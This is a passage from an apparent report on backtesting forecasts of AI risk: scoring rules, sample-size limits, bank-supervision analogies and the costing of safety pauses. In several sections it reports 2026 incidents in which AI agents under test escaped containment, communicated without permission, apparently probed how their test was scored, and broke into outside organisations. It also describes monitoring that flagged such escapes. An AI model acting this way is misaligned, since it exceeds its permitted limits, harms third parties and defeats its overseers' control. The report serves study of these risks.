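1. Choose an information cutoff before the first sign of the incident.
2. List the relevant public record, using the date on which each item was published.
3. Write the question as someone would have asked it at the time, without details that only the incident revealed.
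4. Ask the same question about comparable situations, including those in which nothing happened.
5. Collect forecasts from people or models that don't know the outcomes, and score all the situations together.

Testers are most likely to skip the fourth step, but without it the most alarmist forecaster always gets the best score. For example, there might be 20 situations in which a developer tests agents that can hack, and one of the tests leads to a break-in.

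| Forecast | Brier score on the break-in alone | Brier score on all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for every situation | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 5% for every situation | 0.90 | 0.048 |
| 15% for four situations, including the break-in, and 2% for the rest | 0.72 | 0.040 |

The third forecaster is the most useful, since she could have told the developers which four tests to check. Someone who replayed only the break-in would criticise her for giving it a probability of only 15%.

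### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR's separate investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating without permission while taking a test of hacking ability, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

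A replay could use a cutoff of 10 July. The question should not mention Hugging Face, because nobody had a particular reason to single it out at that point. A fair version would be "Will AI agents that a developer is testing or training break into an outside organisation's systems without permission between 11 July and 30 September?"

Several public documents would have justified a higher probability than a year earlier. In November 2025, Anthropic described what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) was its first to treat a model as having "High" hacking ability, as a precaution. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported rapid progress on hacking tasks. But these documents mostly describe what agents could do if told to. The breach also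 required a test environment that failed to contain the agents, and outsiders knew little about that.

The most useful evidence was not public until 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for rare events, estimates a probability by dividing the number of cases plus one by the number of periods plus two. A forecaster on 10 July who knew of no such break-in in the previous eight quarters would have got a probability of 1/10, or 10%, for the next quarter. If she had known that one of those quarters contained a break-in, she would have got 2/10, or 20%.

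The secrecy also affects the comparison cases. A tester who listed quiet quarters in mid-July would have included Anthropic's second quarter, and two weeks later would have had to reclassify it as a quarter with an incident. Some of the remaining quiet quarters may also contain break-ins that nobody has noticed or disclosed. The tester should leave time for disclosures before scoring, and score again when new ones appear.

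Later incidents show how much depends on the wording of the question.

| Incident in 2026 | Became public | Broke into an outside organisation? | Went beyond the test's or training run's intended limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models and three organisations, from April | 30 July | yes | yes |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | 16 July, before OpenAI knew its role | yes | yes |
| OpenAI agents and US government sites, summer | September | unclear | yes |
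| OpenAI agent and an outside chatbot, 20 September | September | no | yes |

The Associated Press reported the third case in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), and the Press Trust of India reported the fourth in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). A tester who wrote the question after September might choose the broader wording because it covers all four cases. It is safest to take the wording from a question that somebody published before July.

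### Questions about larger disasters

The best-known public questions about AI disasters concern much greater harm than the breach caused, so they would not have covered it. Metaculus forecasters at one point gave an 80% probability that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of damage before 2032. Similar questions on Manifold have deadlines from 2029 to 2070.

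The deadlines for a few questions have passed, including the one in *AIA Forecaster* about an AI cyberattack before 2025. No such disaster happened, but that result doesn't show whether a forecast of 0.1% was better than one of 5%.

Some errors in forecasts can be found before the outcome is known. Manifold's bettors once put the chance of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people before 2029 at 56%, and the chance of one killing at least 1,000 at 55%. Any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so at least one of these probabilities was wrong. Fewer than 15 people had bet on each question, and with so few bettors to correct the prices, the inconsistency could persist.

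## What few cases and shifting conditions allow one to conclude

Many results so far rest on a handful of outcomes, which limits what anyone can learn from them. A tester can calculate this limit before running a backtest.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and a tester calculates the difference between their squared gaps on each one. If those differences have a standard deviation of $s$, then to detect an average improvement of $d$ the tester needs about

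$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

independent questions. The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference between equally good forecasters to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of size $d$. The intervals that Liptay and colleagues published for their 1,417 questions imply standard deviations of roughly 0.10 to 0.20. With the middle value of 0.15, the formula gives:

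| True improvement in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 71 |
| 0.02 | 441 |
| 0.01 | 1,764 |

With 64 markets, AIA Forecaster's live trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.05 or more. A tester who asks one question about each of 20 benchmarks every quarter would need five and a half years to detect an improvement of 0.02, even if all the questions were independent. But 18 questions are enough to identify a very bad forecaster.

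When events are rare, a record without incidents is consistent with many different levels of risk. Suppose a company has launched 30 models without a serious incident. If each launch had a 9.5% risk, the company would still have a 5% chance of completing all 30 without one, because $0.905^{30} \approx 0.05$. Thirty launches are therefore too few to rule out a risk of nearly one in ten. By the same standard, ruling out a risk above 1% would take about 300 launches without an incident.

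Comparing two forecasters of rare events is also slow. If one gives every disaster question 0.1% and the other gives 5%, each question that resolves no favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.05 (0.999/0.95). It takes 60 such questions, all resolving no, to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. A few disasters would distinguish between them much faster. If a forecaster correctly gave three independent events a 5% chance each, all three would happen only once in 8,000 tries. A few cases can therefore refute a confident forecast much more easily than they can confirm one.

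### What bank supervisors learn from 250 days

Bank supervisors have worked with this problem for decades. A bank's risk model estimates each day how much the bank could lose on its trading. A day when the loss exceeds the estimate is called an exception, and this should happen on only 1 day in 100. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, requires banks to count exceptions over the past 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce 2.5 on average. Up to 4 exceptions put the bank in a green zone, 5 to 9 in an amber zone, and 10 or more in a red zone. The multiplier that helps determine how much capital the bank must hold rises from 1.50 in the green zone to 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use its model.

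The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind these zones.

| True rate of exceptions | Average number in 250 days | Chance of the green zone | Chance of avoiding the red zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 97.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.5% |

A model with twice the intended rate of exceptions falls in the green zone 44% of the time, while an accurate model falls outside it 11% of the time. Moving the boundary makes one of these errors less common and the other more common. The Committee therefore rejected a single pass mark and created the amber zone, in which a bank can present more evidence about its model.

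A formal statistical test does no better. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, gave his name to a standard test that compares the observed rate of exceptions with the promised rate $p$. For $x$ exceptions in $n$ days, the tester calculates

$$LR = 2\left[x\ln\frac{x/n}{p} + (n-x)\ln\frac{1-x/n}{1-p}\right]$$

and rejects the model at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84. With 250 days and a promised rate of 1%, five exceptions give 1.96, six give 3.56 and seven give 5.50. The tester therefore needs at least seven exceptions to conclude that there are too many. A model that is wrong by a factor of two produces that many only about a quarter of the time. To detect such a model 80% of the time, the tester would need about 1,000 days, or four years of trading.

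The power of these tests depends mostly on the expected number of misses, not the number of observations. The AI Incident Database's snapshots would allow 18 quarterly tests by December 2026. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 90% ranges would miss 1.8 times on average. A rule that rejects forecasters with four or more misses would have a 10% chance of rejecting her, and a 50% chance of accepting a forecaster who misses twice as often as she should. Those error rates are close to the banks', although the banks have 14 times as many observations.

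### Outcomes that move together

These calculations assume independent outcomes, and AI benchmarks tend to rise together because the same new models set records on many of them. If the errors on $n$ questions have an average correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information on the average error as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. Twenty benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.9 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 2. Even slight correlation matters in large sets. If the score differences on the 441 questions above have a correlation of just 0.01, they are worth only 82 independent questions.

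Correlation between outcomes can also make a good forecaster look bad. Suppose a new training method arrives in one year out of five. In such a year, each of 20 benchmarks has a 42% chance of passing some threshold, and in other years each has a 2% chance. A forecaster who can't predict when the method will arrive is right to give each benchmark a 10% chance. If eight or more pass, a tester who assumes independence will calculate that this had a 0.04% chance and reject her forecasts. The true chance was about 13%. *Validation of Default Probabilities* reports that lenders who ignore correlation can likewise reject credit forecasts that perform well.

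Using several forecasting methods doesn't necessarily add independent evidence. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasting a technology's cost from the passage of time with forecasting it from the amount produced so far. In the vast majority of cases, both forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Two trend forecasts that agree about AI may likewise share an error. To estimate uncertainty, a tester should resample whole quarters instead of single questions, so that outcomes with a common cause stay together. This usually leaves very few quarters, which reflects how little evidence there is.

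### Choosing methods and cases after the fact

A tester who tries many methods on one short history will usually find one that looks good by luck. Suppose 20 methods are all exactly as accurate as the baseline, and the tester scores them on 50 questions. If the difference between a method's score and the baseline's has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, each method's measured advantage will typically be off by 0.021. If those errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to beat the baseline by about 0.04 on average, twice the improvement that took 441 questions to detect. The mathematician David Bailey and his colleagues call this backtest overfitting in their work on investment strategies.

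Researchers can overfit without meaning to by adjusting their method each time they see its score. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that their best forecaster may be more accurate and better calibrated partly because it was overfitted to their questions. Researchers should freeze the method before the final test and report how many methods they tried, including the ones they abandoned.

Judging forecasters only by the disasters that happened is a different selection error. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part, which is the best possible forecast, and a larger random part. They also tested an extremist who always adds 2.5 to the best forecast, although only about one outcome in 20 exceeds 1.64.

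| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Best possible plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecasts terribly overall but does best on the highest outcomes. Most of those were high partly because the random part happened to be large, which no honest forecaster could have known. This effect weakens as outcomes become more predictable, so it is most dangerous when judging forecasts of events that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes, financial crises and, probably, serious AI incidents.

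Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters could change over time was the most accurate over all quarters, but it looked worse than a simpler model with fixed parameters on the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth or highest inflation. On the high-inflation quarters, all four models tested appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than one quarter ahead, which makes little sense.

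Sorting cases by outcome before evaluating the forecasts biases a backtest, even if it includes cases where no incident occurred. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that this bias arises even when the forecasts are calibrated. If an AI company sorts its launches this way, its forecasters will seem to have underestimated the risk of launches that went badly and overestimated the risk of those that went well. The company should instead sort launches by forecast and check, for example, how often an incident followed a forecast above 20%.

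Researchers have designed scores that give extra weight to extreme outcomes without rewarding exaggeration. But Lerch and colleagues found that these rarely identify the better forecaster more reliably than ordinary scores do. If no extreme outcome occurs, the weighted scores they tested can favour the forecaster who thought one least likely. For AI disasters that have never happened, such a score would favour forecasters who underestimate the risk.

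### When the measuring scale changes

More cases would help only if they had the same measurements. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast AI milestones from public data and found that different measures often covered different systems. His audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 43 have an estimate of training compute and 26 have a METR time horizon, but only seven have both. All 35 models with openly available weights have a compute estimate and none has a METR horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed models have no compute estimate. A forecaster studying how compute affects time horizons therefore has only seven systems to use, most of them from before companies stopped disclosing enough information to estimate their compute. None of the audit's closed models from 2026 has a compute estimate.

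By Costa's count, METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative events in his record, or 73.2%. Using a standard measure of concentration, he calculates that the record has the equivalent of 1.85 equally large sources. The 73.2% share probably overstates METR's dominance, since 52 is the number that results from counting both a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 models. Counting each model once would give METR 26 of 45 events, or 58%, which still leaves much of the evidence dependent on one organisation's tasks and methods.

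A forecaster who combines results from old and new versions of a benchmark could also mistake the change of tasks for an acceleration in AI progress. Costa compared the horizons of seven models on METR's old and new task sets and found that each doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that rate, horizons that doubled every 207 days on the old tasks would double every 172 days on the new ones, even if AI progressed at the same pace.

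Seven models are too few to detect small changes of scale reliably. They gave an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 25%. To detect a 10% change, Costa estimates that METR's two versions would need 31 models in common, and that a similar comparison of two exam benchmark versions, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, would need 23. These estimates assume that additional models would have the same spread of scores and the same amount of noise. A benchmark's developers could use fewer by choosing weak, average and strong models to test on both versions.

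Costa's paper is a single-author preprint. He selected the systems for the forecast he was trying to make, so his percentages don't describe AI evaluation as a whole. His comparison of task sets also treats the old scores as exact. But seven systems are too few to support a detailed model of how compute affects time horizons, whether or not they are a representative sample.

### How much history to use

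Even with a stable scale, a forecaster has to decide how far back to look. More history gives a better estimate of the average pace, but it may describe conditions that no longer hold. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived how forecast errors grow if a technology improves at a steady average pace with random shocks each year. If $K$ is the typical size of a shock, a forecast $\tau$ years ahead from $m$ years of changes has an average squared error of

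$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks, and no amount of history can remove it. The second comes from misjudging the pace and shrinks as $m$ grows.

Suppose a capability index has yearly shocks of 3 points. In one world it has always risen by 15 points a year, and in the other it rose by 8 points a year until two years ago and by 15 since then. The table shows the typical error, in points, of a forecaster who uses the last two years and one who uses the last eight. (The numbers are invented.)

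| History used | 1 year ahead, steady pace | 1 year ahead, changed pace | 3 years ahead, steady pace | 3 years ahead, changed pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.7 | 3.7 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 8 years | 3.2 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 16.9 |

For a one-year forecast, the longer history helps a little if the pace was steady and does a lot of harm if it changed. For a three-year forecast, it helps more but can also do much more harm. The short history does well here partly because it starts exactly when the pace changed, and a real forecaster wouldn't know when that was.

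Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of dozens of technologies using windows of past data of different lengths, and errors fell as the window grew from 4 years to 16. They concluded that trends sometimes break, but the breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. This is a good reason to prefer long windows for solar panels, but a weaker one for AI, where the change of pace in time horizons made the long-run trend a poor guide to 2026.

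A compromise is to use a long history but let the pace drift, so that recent data count for more. The best economic model in Lerch and colleagues' comparison did this. But more complicated versions that predicted growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates together did no better than the simple ones, probably because they had too many parameters for the data. AI forecasters have much less data than economists, enough to let only one or two parameters drift.

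### Borrowing evidence from other cases

Forecasters can also use evidence from other cases, but they then have to assume something about how those cases relate to the one they are forecasting.

Farmer and Lafond show how to use data from other technologies. They backtested forecasts on the cost records of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. From every possible past date, they forecast the cost in each later year of the record by assuming that the average change of the previous five years would continue. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which they used the 6,391 that looked no more than 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's usual yearly fluctuation to compare fast, erratic technologies such as DNA sequencing with slow, steady ones such as milk production.

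After this adjustment, errors grew with the forecast horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explained the difference by assuming that a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another. With that change, a single curve described the errors for all the technologies fairly well. They used it to estimate a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, an estimate that one technology's record could hardly support.

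Farmer and Lafond make up for the missing data by assuming that all technologies follow the same kind of random process and differ only in their average pace and volatility. The backtest supports this assumption, but less strongly than 6,391 forecasts suggest, because the forecasts overlap and Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the link between successive years to match the errors. They also dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to drop, so the test probably makes trends look somewhat more dependable than they were.

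Someone forecasting AI capabilities could pool errors across benchmarks in the same way, after converting the scores to a scale without a maximum. But models from the same few companies set the records on most benchmarks, so 50 benchmarks would provide far less evidence than 50 technologies.

For incidents, a forecaster can use partial pooling, which moves the estimate for each type of incident towards the average for all types. If type $i$ has $x_i$ incidents in $t_i$ years, and the average type has $\bar\lambda$ a year, the estimate is

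$$\hat\lambda_i = \frac{x_i + w\bar\lambda}{t_i + w}$$

where $w$ is the number of years of data that the average is worth. Suppose the average is one incident a year and $w$ is 4. A type with no incidents in two years gets an estimate of 0.67 a year instead of zero, and a type with six gets 1.67 instead of 3.

Partial pooling assumes that the types resemble one another enough for the average to be informative. The forecaster can estimate $w$ from how much the rates differ beyond chance, but with six or seven types the estimate is little better than a guess. The assumption is also least credible for a new type of incident with no record, which is where forecasters need it most. They could at least use a rolling-origin test to check whether pooled estimates predicted the next year's incidents better than separate ones.

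Near misses are more common than accidents, but using them to forecast accidents requires an estimate of how often they cause harm. Suppose AI agents have exceeded their permitted limits 40 times in tests, and 2 of those cases harmed an outside organisation. A forecaster who expects agents to exceed their limits 80 times next year would predict 4 harmful cases. This assumes that the harmful share stays the same, although better containment could lower it and more capable agents could raise it. The share itself is also uncertain, because 2 harmful cases out of 40 are compatible with anything from 0.6% to 17%. The prediction could be anywhere from less than 1 to more than 13. Counts of near misses, like counts of incidents, may also rise only because people report more of them.

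### Preparing for the next change

There are too few real changes of pace in AI to learn how well forecasting methods handle them. A tester can instead simulate thousands of histories, each with a change of known size at a known date, and measure how long each method takes to detect the change and how many false alarms it produces. Farmer and Lafond similarly simulated copies of their data, with the same number of technologies and years, to see how large the errors should be if their model was right, but they did not simulate changes of pace.

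Simulation assumes that the invented changes resemble the real ones. If every simulated change is a sudden doubling of pace, the tester will learn nothing about how a method handles gradual slowdowns or changes of benchmark. A method that fails in simple simulations is unlikely to work on real data, but success in them is much weaker evidence that a method will work.

Forecasters can also widen their ranges after misses. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% ranges, and makes them 20% wider after each miss and 2% narrower after each success. Nine successes and one miss leave the width almost unchanged, so over time her ranges will settle at about the right width, even if she doesn't know what changed. The Basel Committee's multiplier works on a similar principle. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest a 2% rate instead of 1%, and if losses follow a normal distribution, the bank would need a risk estimate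 about 13% higher to restore the 1% rate. The multiplier for five exceptions, 1.70, is 13% higher than the ordinary 1.50. The Committee warns that the increase should be larger if extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies.

This method replaces missing data with the assumption that the next errors will be about as large as the recent ones. It also needs frequent forecasts. If errors suddenly double, the forecaster above needs four misses to double the width of her ranges, which takes at least a year with quarterly forecasts. Wider ranges may also reflect the uncertainty accurately but be too wide to be useful, like the eight-year range for the date at which agents would match experts on RE-Bench.

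Fixing the rules in advance removes the temptation to choose a convenient window, benchmark version or pass mark later, though it also adds no data. Costa recommends that forecasters freeze their backtest procedure and say how they will score it after a measurement changes. The rules can also cover changes of pace. A forecaster might plan to switch from eight years of history to two if two quarterly results in a row fall outside her 90% range on the same side. If the pace is steady, her ranges are calibrated and the results are independent, any given pair of quarters has only a 0.5% chance of triggering the switch by chance. The drawback is that she will keep using the old trend for at least six months after a real change.

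A fixed rule depends on its author having foreseen the kind of change that occurs. This one would miss a change too small to push results outside the range, and a new set of benchmark tasks could trigger it by mistake. The forecaster should be free to overrule it, provided she records her reason and keeps scoring what the rule would have predicted. Bank supervisors accepted similar weaknesses. The Basel Committee's *Application guidance* (2019) concedes that no version of its test can catch every bad model without wrongly flagging many good ones, but prefers a clear, imperfect framework to judgement alone.

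## Pricing the decisions that AI forecasts would have changed

The AI Digest survey also asked about events that might call for a decision. For each of four areas, respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would report a higher level of pre-safeguard risk from its models by the end of 2025. Epoch AI lists the median forecasts and the results.

| Area | Rise in OpenAI's risk level | Median forecast | Result | Squared gap |
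|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | medium to high | 30% | yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | void | |

The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. The persuasion question is void because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. If OpenAI had kept the category and its level had not risen, the average would have been 0.23.

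### The same forecasts at two prices

Suppose each rise called for safeguards that a company could prepare in advance at a cost of $C$. A company caught unprepared loses 100, and preparation averts the whole loss. By the cost-loss rule, it should prepare whenever the forecast exceeds $C/100$. (These costs are illustrative.)

| Policy | Total expense if $C$ = 20 | Total expense if $C$ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
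| Never prepare | 300 | 300 |
| Always prepare | 60 | 150 |
| Follow the survey's forecasts | 60 | 200 |
| Perfect foresight | 60 | 150 |

If preparing costs 20, the company prepares after all three forecasts and does as well as it would with perfect foresight, even though the forecasts score worse than a coin toss. If preparing costs 50, the 30% forecast is too low to justify it, so the company pays 100 for two preparations and loses 100 on the third rise. It would have saved 50 by ignoring the forecasts and preparing all three times.

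Neither column shows whether the respondents had any foresight. All three levels rose, so someone who always raised the alarm would have got the best possible result at both prices. Relative value can't be calculated either, because always preparing costs the same as perfect foresight, so the formula would divide by zero.

A better test would include questions that resolved no, and some could have been drawn from OpenAI's framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, so a question about reaching that level by the end of 2025 would have resolved no. If the survey had included three such questions, each with a median forecast below 50%, always preparing, at 50 per question, would have cost 300. Following the forecasts would still have cost 200 and perfect foresight 150, giving a relative value of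 0.67.

The survey's one expensive mistake also depends on a disputed result. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the weapons question unresolved because OpenAI's new framework measured that risk differently. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition. Metaculus resolved its copies of the cybersecurity and autonomy questions as yes, but its page on the weapons question showed a 10% chance and no resolution. Without this question, the average Brier score falls to 0.14, and following the forecasts costs the same as perfect foresight at both prices.

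Epoch AI attributes the low forecast partly to the question's wording. A model could reach the high level either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training create a known one. Many respondents argued that helping an expert develop a new threat would be hard, but the second route alone was enough. They also doubted that models could help non-experts much.

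### Which forecast could have changed a decision

Binksmith and colleagues explain that OpenAI's rules at the time required safeguards on a released model only if its risk without them was high or critical. The risk levels for cybersecurity and autonomy rose only to medium. Of the three forecasts, only the one on weapons concerned a level that would have required safeguards, and it was the one most respondents got wrong.

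The other two forecasts also gave little warning. Both levels had risen by April 2025, within three months after the survey closed. If safeguards that start late avert only 40% of the loss, the threshold at a cost of 20 rises from 20% to 50%.

Even a perfect forecast on weapons might have added little to what OpenAI already knew. In its safety report on Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, OpenAI had warned before April 2025 that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. It expected them to cross that threshold soon. OpenAI later wrote that it had outlined stronger biological safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the threshold. A backtest that prices decisions should credit the survey only with any improvement on these preparations, such as an earlier start.

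### What the 2026 pauses cost

Real costs are harder to find. The best evidence on the cost of delay comes from the pauses that followed the Hugging Face breach and other incidents in 2026.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | until 28 August |
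| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most advanced models | no end date announced |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | no new date announced |

The dates for OpenAI's summer pauses come from *Path to Astra* and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's pause, and *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) covers OpenAI's September decisions. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure.

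It did publish one useful number. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks. A tester can use this to compare monitoring with a pause without knowing the price of either. If OpenAI had started monitoring $w$ weeks earlier, the extra computing would have equalled $0.2w$ weeks of the monitored work. If that had a probability $p$ of avoiding a two-week pause in the same work, it would have broken even when

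$$2p = 0.2w, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p = 0.1w$$

To save as much computing as it uses, four weeks of monitoring would need a 40% chance of avoiding the pause, and ten weeks would need to be certain to avoid it. A full year would have to avoid more than five such pauses. OpenAI's main reason for monitoring must therefore be to prevent other harm.

This calculation leaves out two large effects. A company can use chips idled by a pause for other work, as OpenAI did when it continued smaller training runs, so the pause may not waste all of their computing time. But a late product can cost far more than idle chips, and the cost depends on whether later products are also delayed.

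The summer pauses are also hard to classify. A company that stops training to prevent an incident incurs the cost of protection, $C$. OpenAI stopped after an incident, so part of its pause counts toward the loss, $L$, that earlier protection might have averted. Entering the same two weeks under both $C$ and $L$ would double-count them.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to a pure precaution, but it cost OpenAI less than the value of a whole model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base, and reports Sam Altman's comment that the model would not have been good for users. If Altman is right, OpenAI might have withheld it for commercial reasons anyway, and the precaution cost even less.

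### How much harm a safeguard averts

OpenAI has replayed the Hugging Face breach to test its new monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems, which would have left plenty of time to stop them.

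The replay is weak evidence about future incidents because OpenAI strengthened its monitoring after learning how this breach happened. A better test came in September, when a model reached the live internet during training through a configuration error. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the monitoring did not prevent the escape, and a faster attack could do its damage in 15 minutes.

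Neither case shows how much time false alarms would waste. OpenAI's staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. To measure the lost time, a tester would also need to replay ordinary training runs, count the alerts and add up the delays.

There may also have been a cheaper way to prevent the breach. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used for released models would have stopped it. If so, the relevant decision in July might have been whether to extend those safeguards to internal tests, rather than whether to build new ones.

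The loss is harder to estimate than the cost. Neither of OpenAI's posts gives a dollar figure for the damage to Hugging Face. For much larger disasters, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. These figures are minimums for severe harm, not estimates of the loss from an incident, but they offer a starting point for $L$.

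### Using ranges to find the break-even probability

When the inputs are this uncertain, a tester can enter ranges and calculate the probability at which acting starts to pay. The example below concerns a company that could hold back a model for a month to add safeguards. The probability is the chance of a severe incident in the year after release. (The ranges are invented, except that the loss follows OpenAI's definition.)

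| Input | Values that favour waiting | Values that favour release |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay | $0.2bn | $2bn |
| Share of the loss averted | 50% | 10% |
| Loss from a severe incident | $500bn | $200bn |
| Break-even probability | 0.08% | 10% |

The company should wait if the forecast is above 10% and release the model if it is below 0.08%, whichever input values are correct. Between those thresholds, the decision depends on the inputs. The range is 125-fold because its endpoints combine the most extreme input values. If the three inputs are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the break-even probabilities lie between about 0.2% and 4%.

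The company should investigate the cost first, because its tenfold range is the widest in the table and the company is well placed to investigate it. Narrowing that range to a factor of two would reduce the full range from 125-fold to 25-fold.

A forecast that OpenAI will report a higher risk level can't be used in this comparison without an estimate of how much such a model adds to the risk of disaster, because most dangerous models will not cause one. Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues put the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched top virologists, which gives a rough estimate of 1.2 percentage points for the added risk.

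If the survey's 30% were the chance that such a model would arrive, the expected increase in risk would be 0.36 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if the model were certain to arrive. A company with a break-even probability of 0.1% would wait in both cases, and one with a break-even probability of 5% would wait in neither. Only a company with a break-even probability between 0.36% and 1.2% would have made a different decision because of the low forecast. This calculation demonstrates the method and is not an estimate for OpenAI, because matching virologists on a test is different from reaching OpenAI's threshold, and the experts were estimating the risk from AI in general, while one company's safeguards could avert only part of that risk.

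### Who pays for the delay and who suffers the harm

A developer and the public should often act at different probabilities, because the developer pays much of the cost of waiting but bears only part of the harm. In the next example, a month's delay averts half the loss. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Developer alone | Everyone, including the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a month's delay | $0.5bn | $1bn |
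| Loss from a severe incident | $10bn | $200bn |
| Break-even probability | 10% | 1% |

At a risk of 3%, the developer gains by releasing the model, but society would be better off if the developer waited, even if everyone agrees on the forecast. A costed backtest should therefore state whose gains and losses it counts, and ideally give results for both the developer and society.

Limiting access to an AI model can also harm the public. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the limits on GPT-6 Astra also prevent some agencies and businesses from using it to fix their own security flaws. OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If an attacker exploits a flaw that the model would have helped someone fix, the limits have caused a loss as well as preventing others.

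Competition changes both break-even probabilities. If the developer's customers move to a rival during the delay, the developer's cost might double to $1 billion, which would raise its break-even probability to 20%. The rival gains the extra amount the developer loses, so society's cost stays the same. But if the rival's model is just as dangerous, the delay might avert only a quarter of the total loss instead of half, which would double society's break-even probability to 2%.

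Common rules could reverse both effects by making rivals wait too. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI has proposed common capability thresholds, at which developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going further. One aim is to keep cautious companies from losing out commercially. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because of its September pause. A tester replaying the decision to pause should run one version in which OpenAI waits alone and another in which its rivals also wait.

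### If-then commitments as rules for a replay

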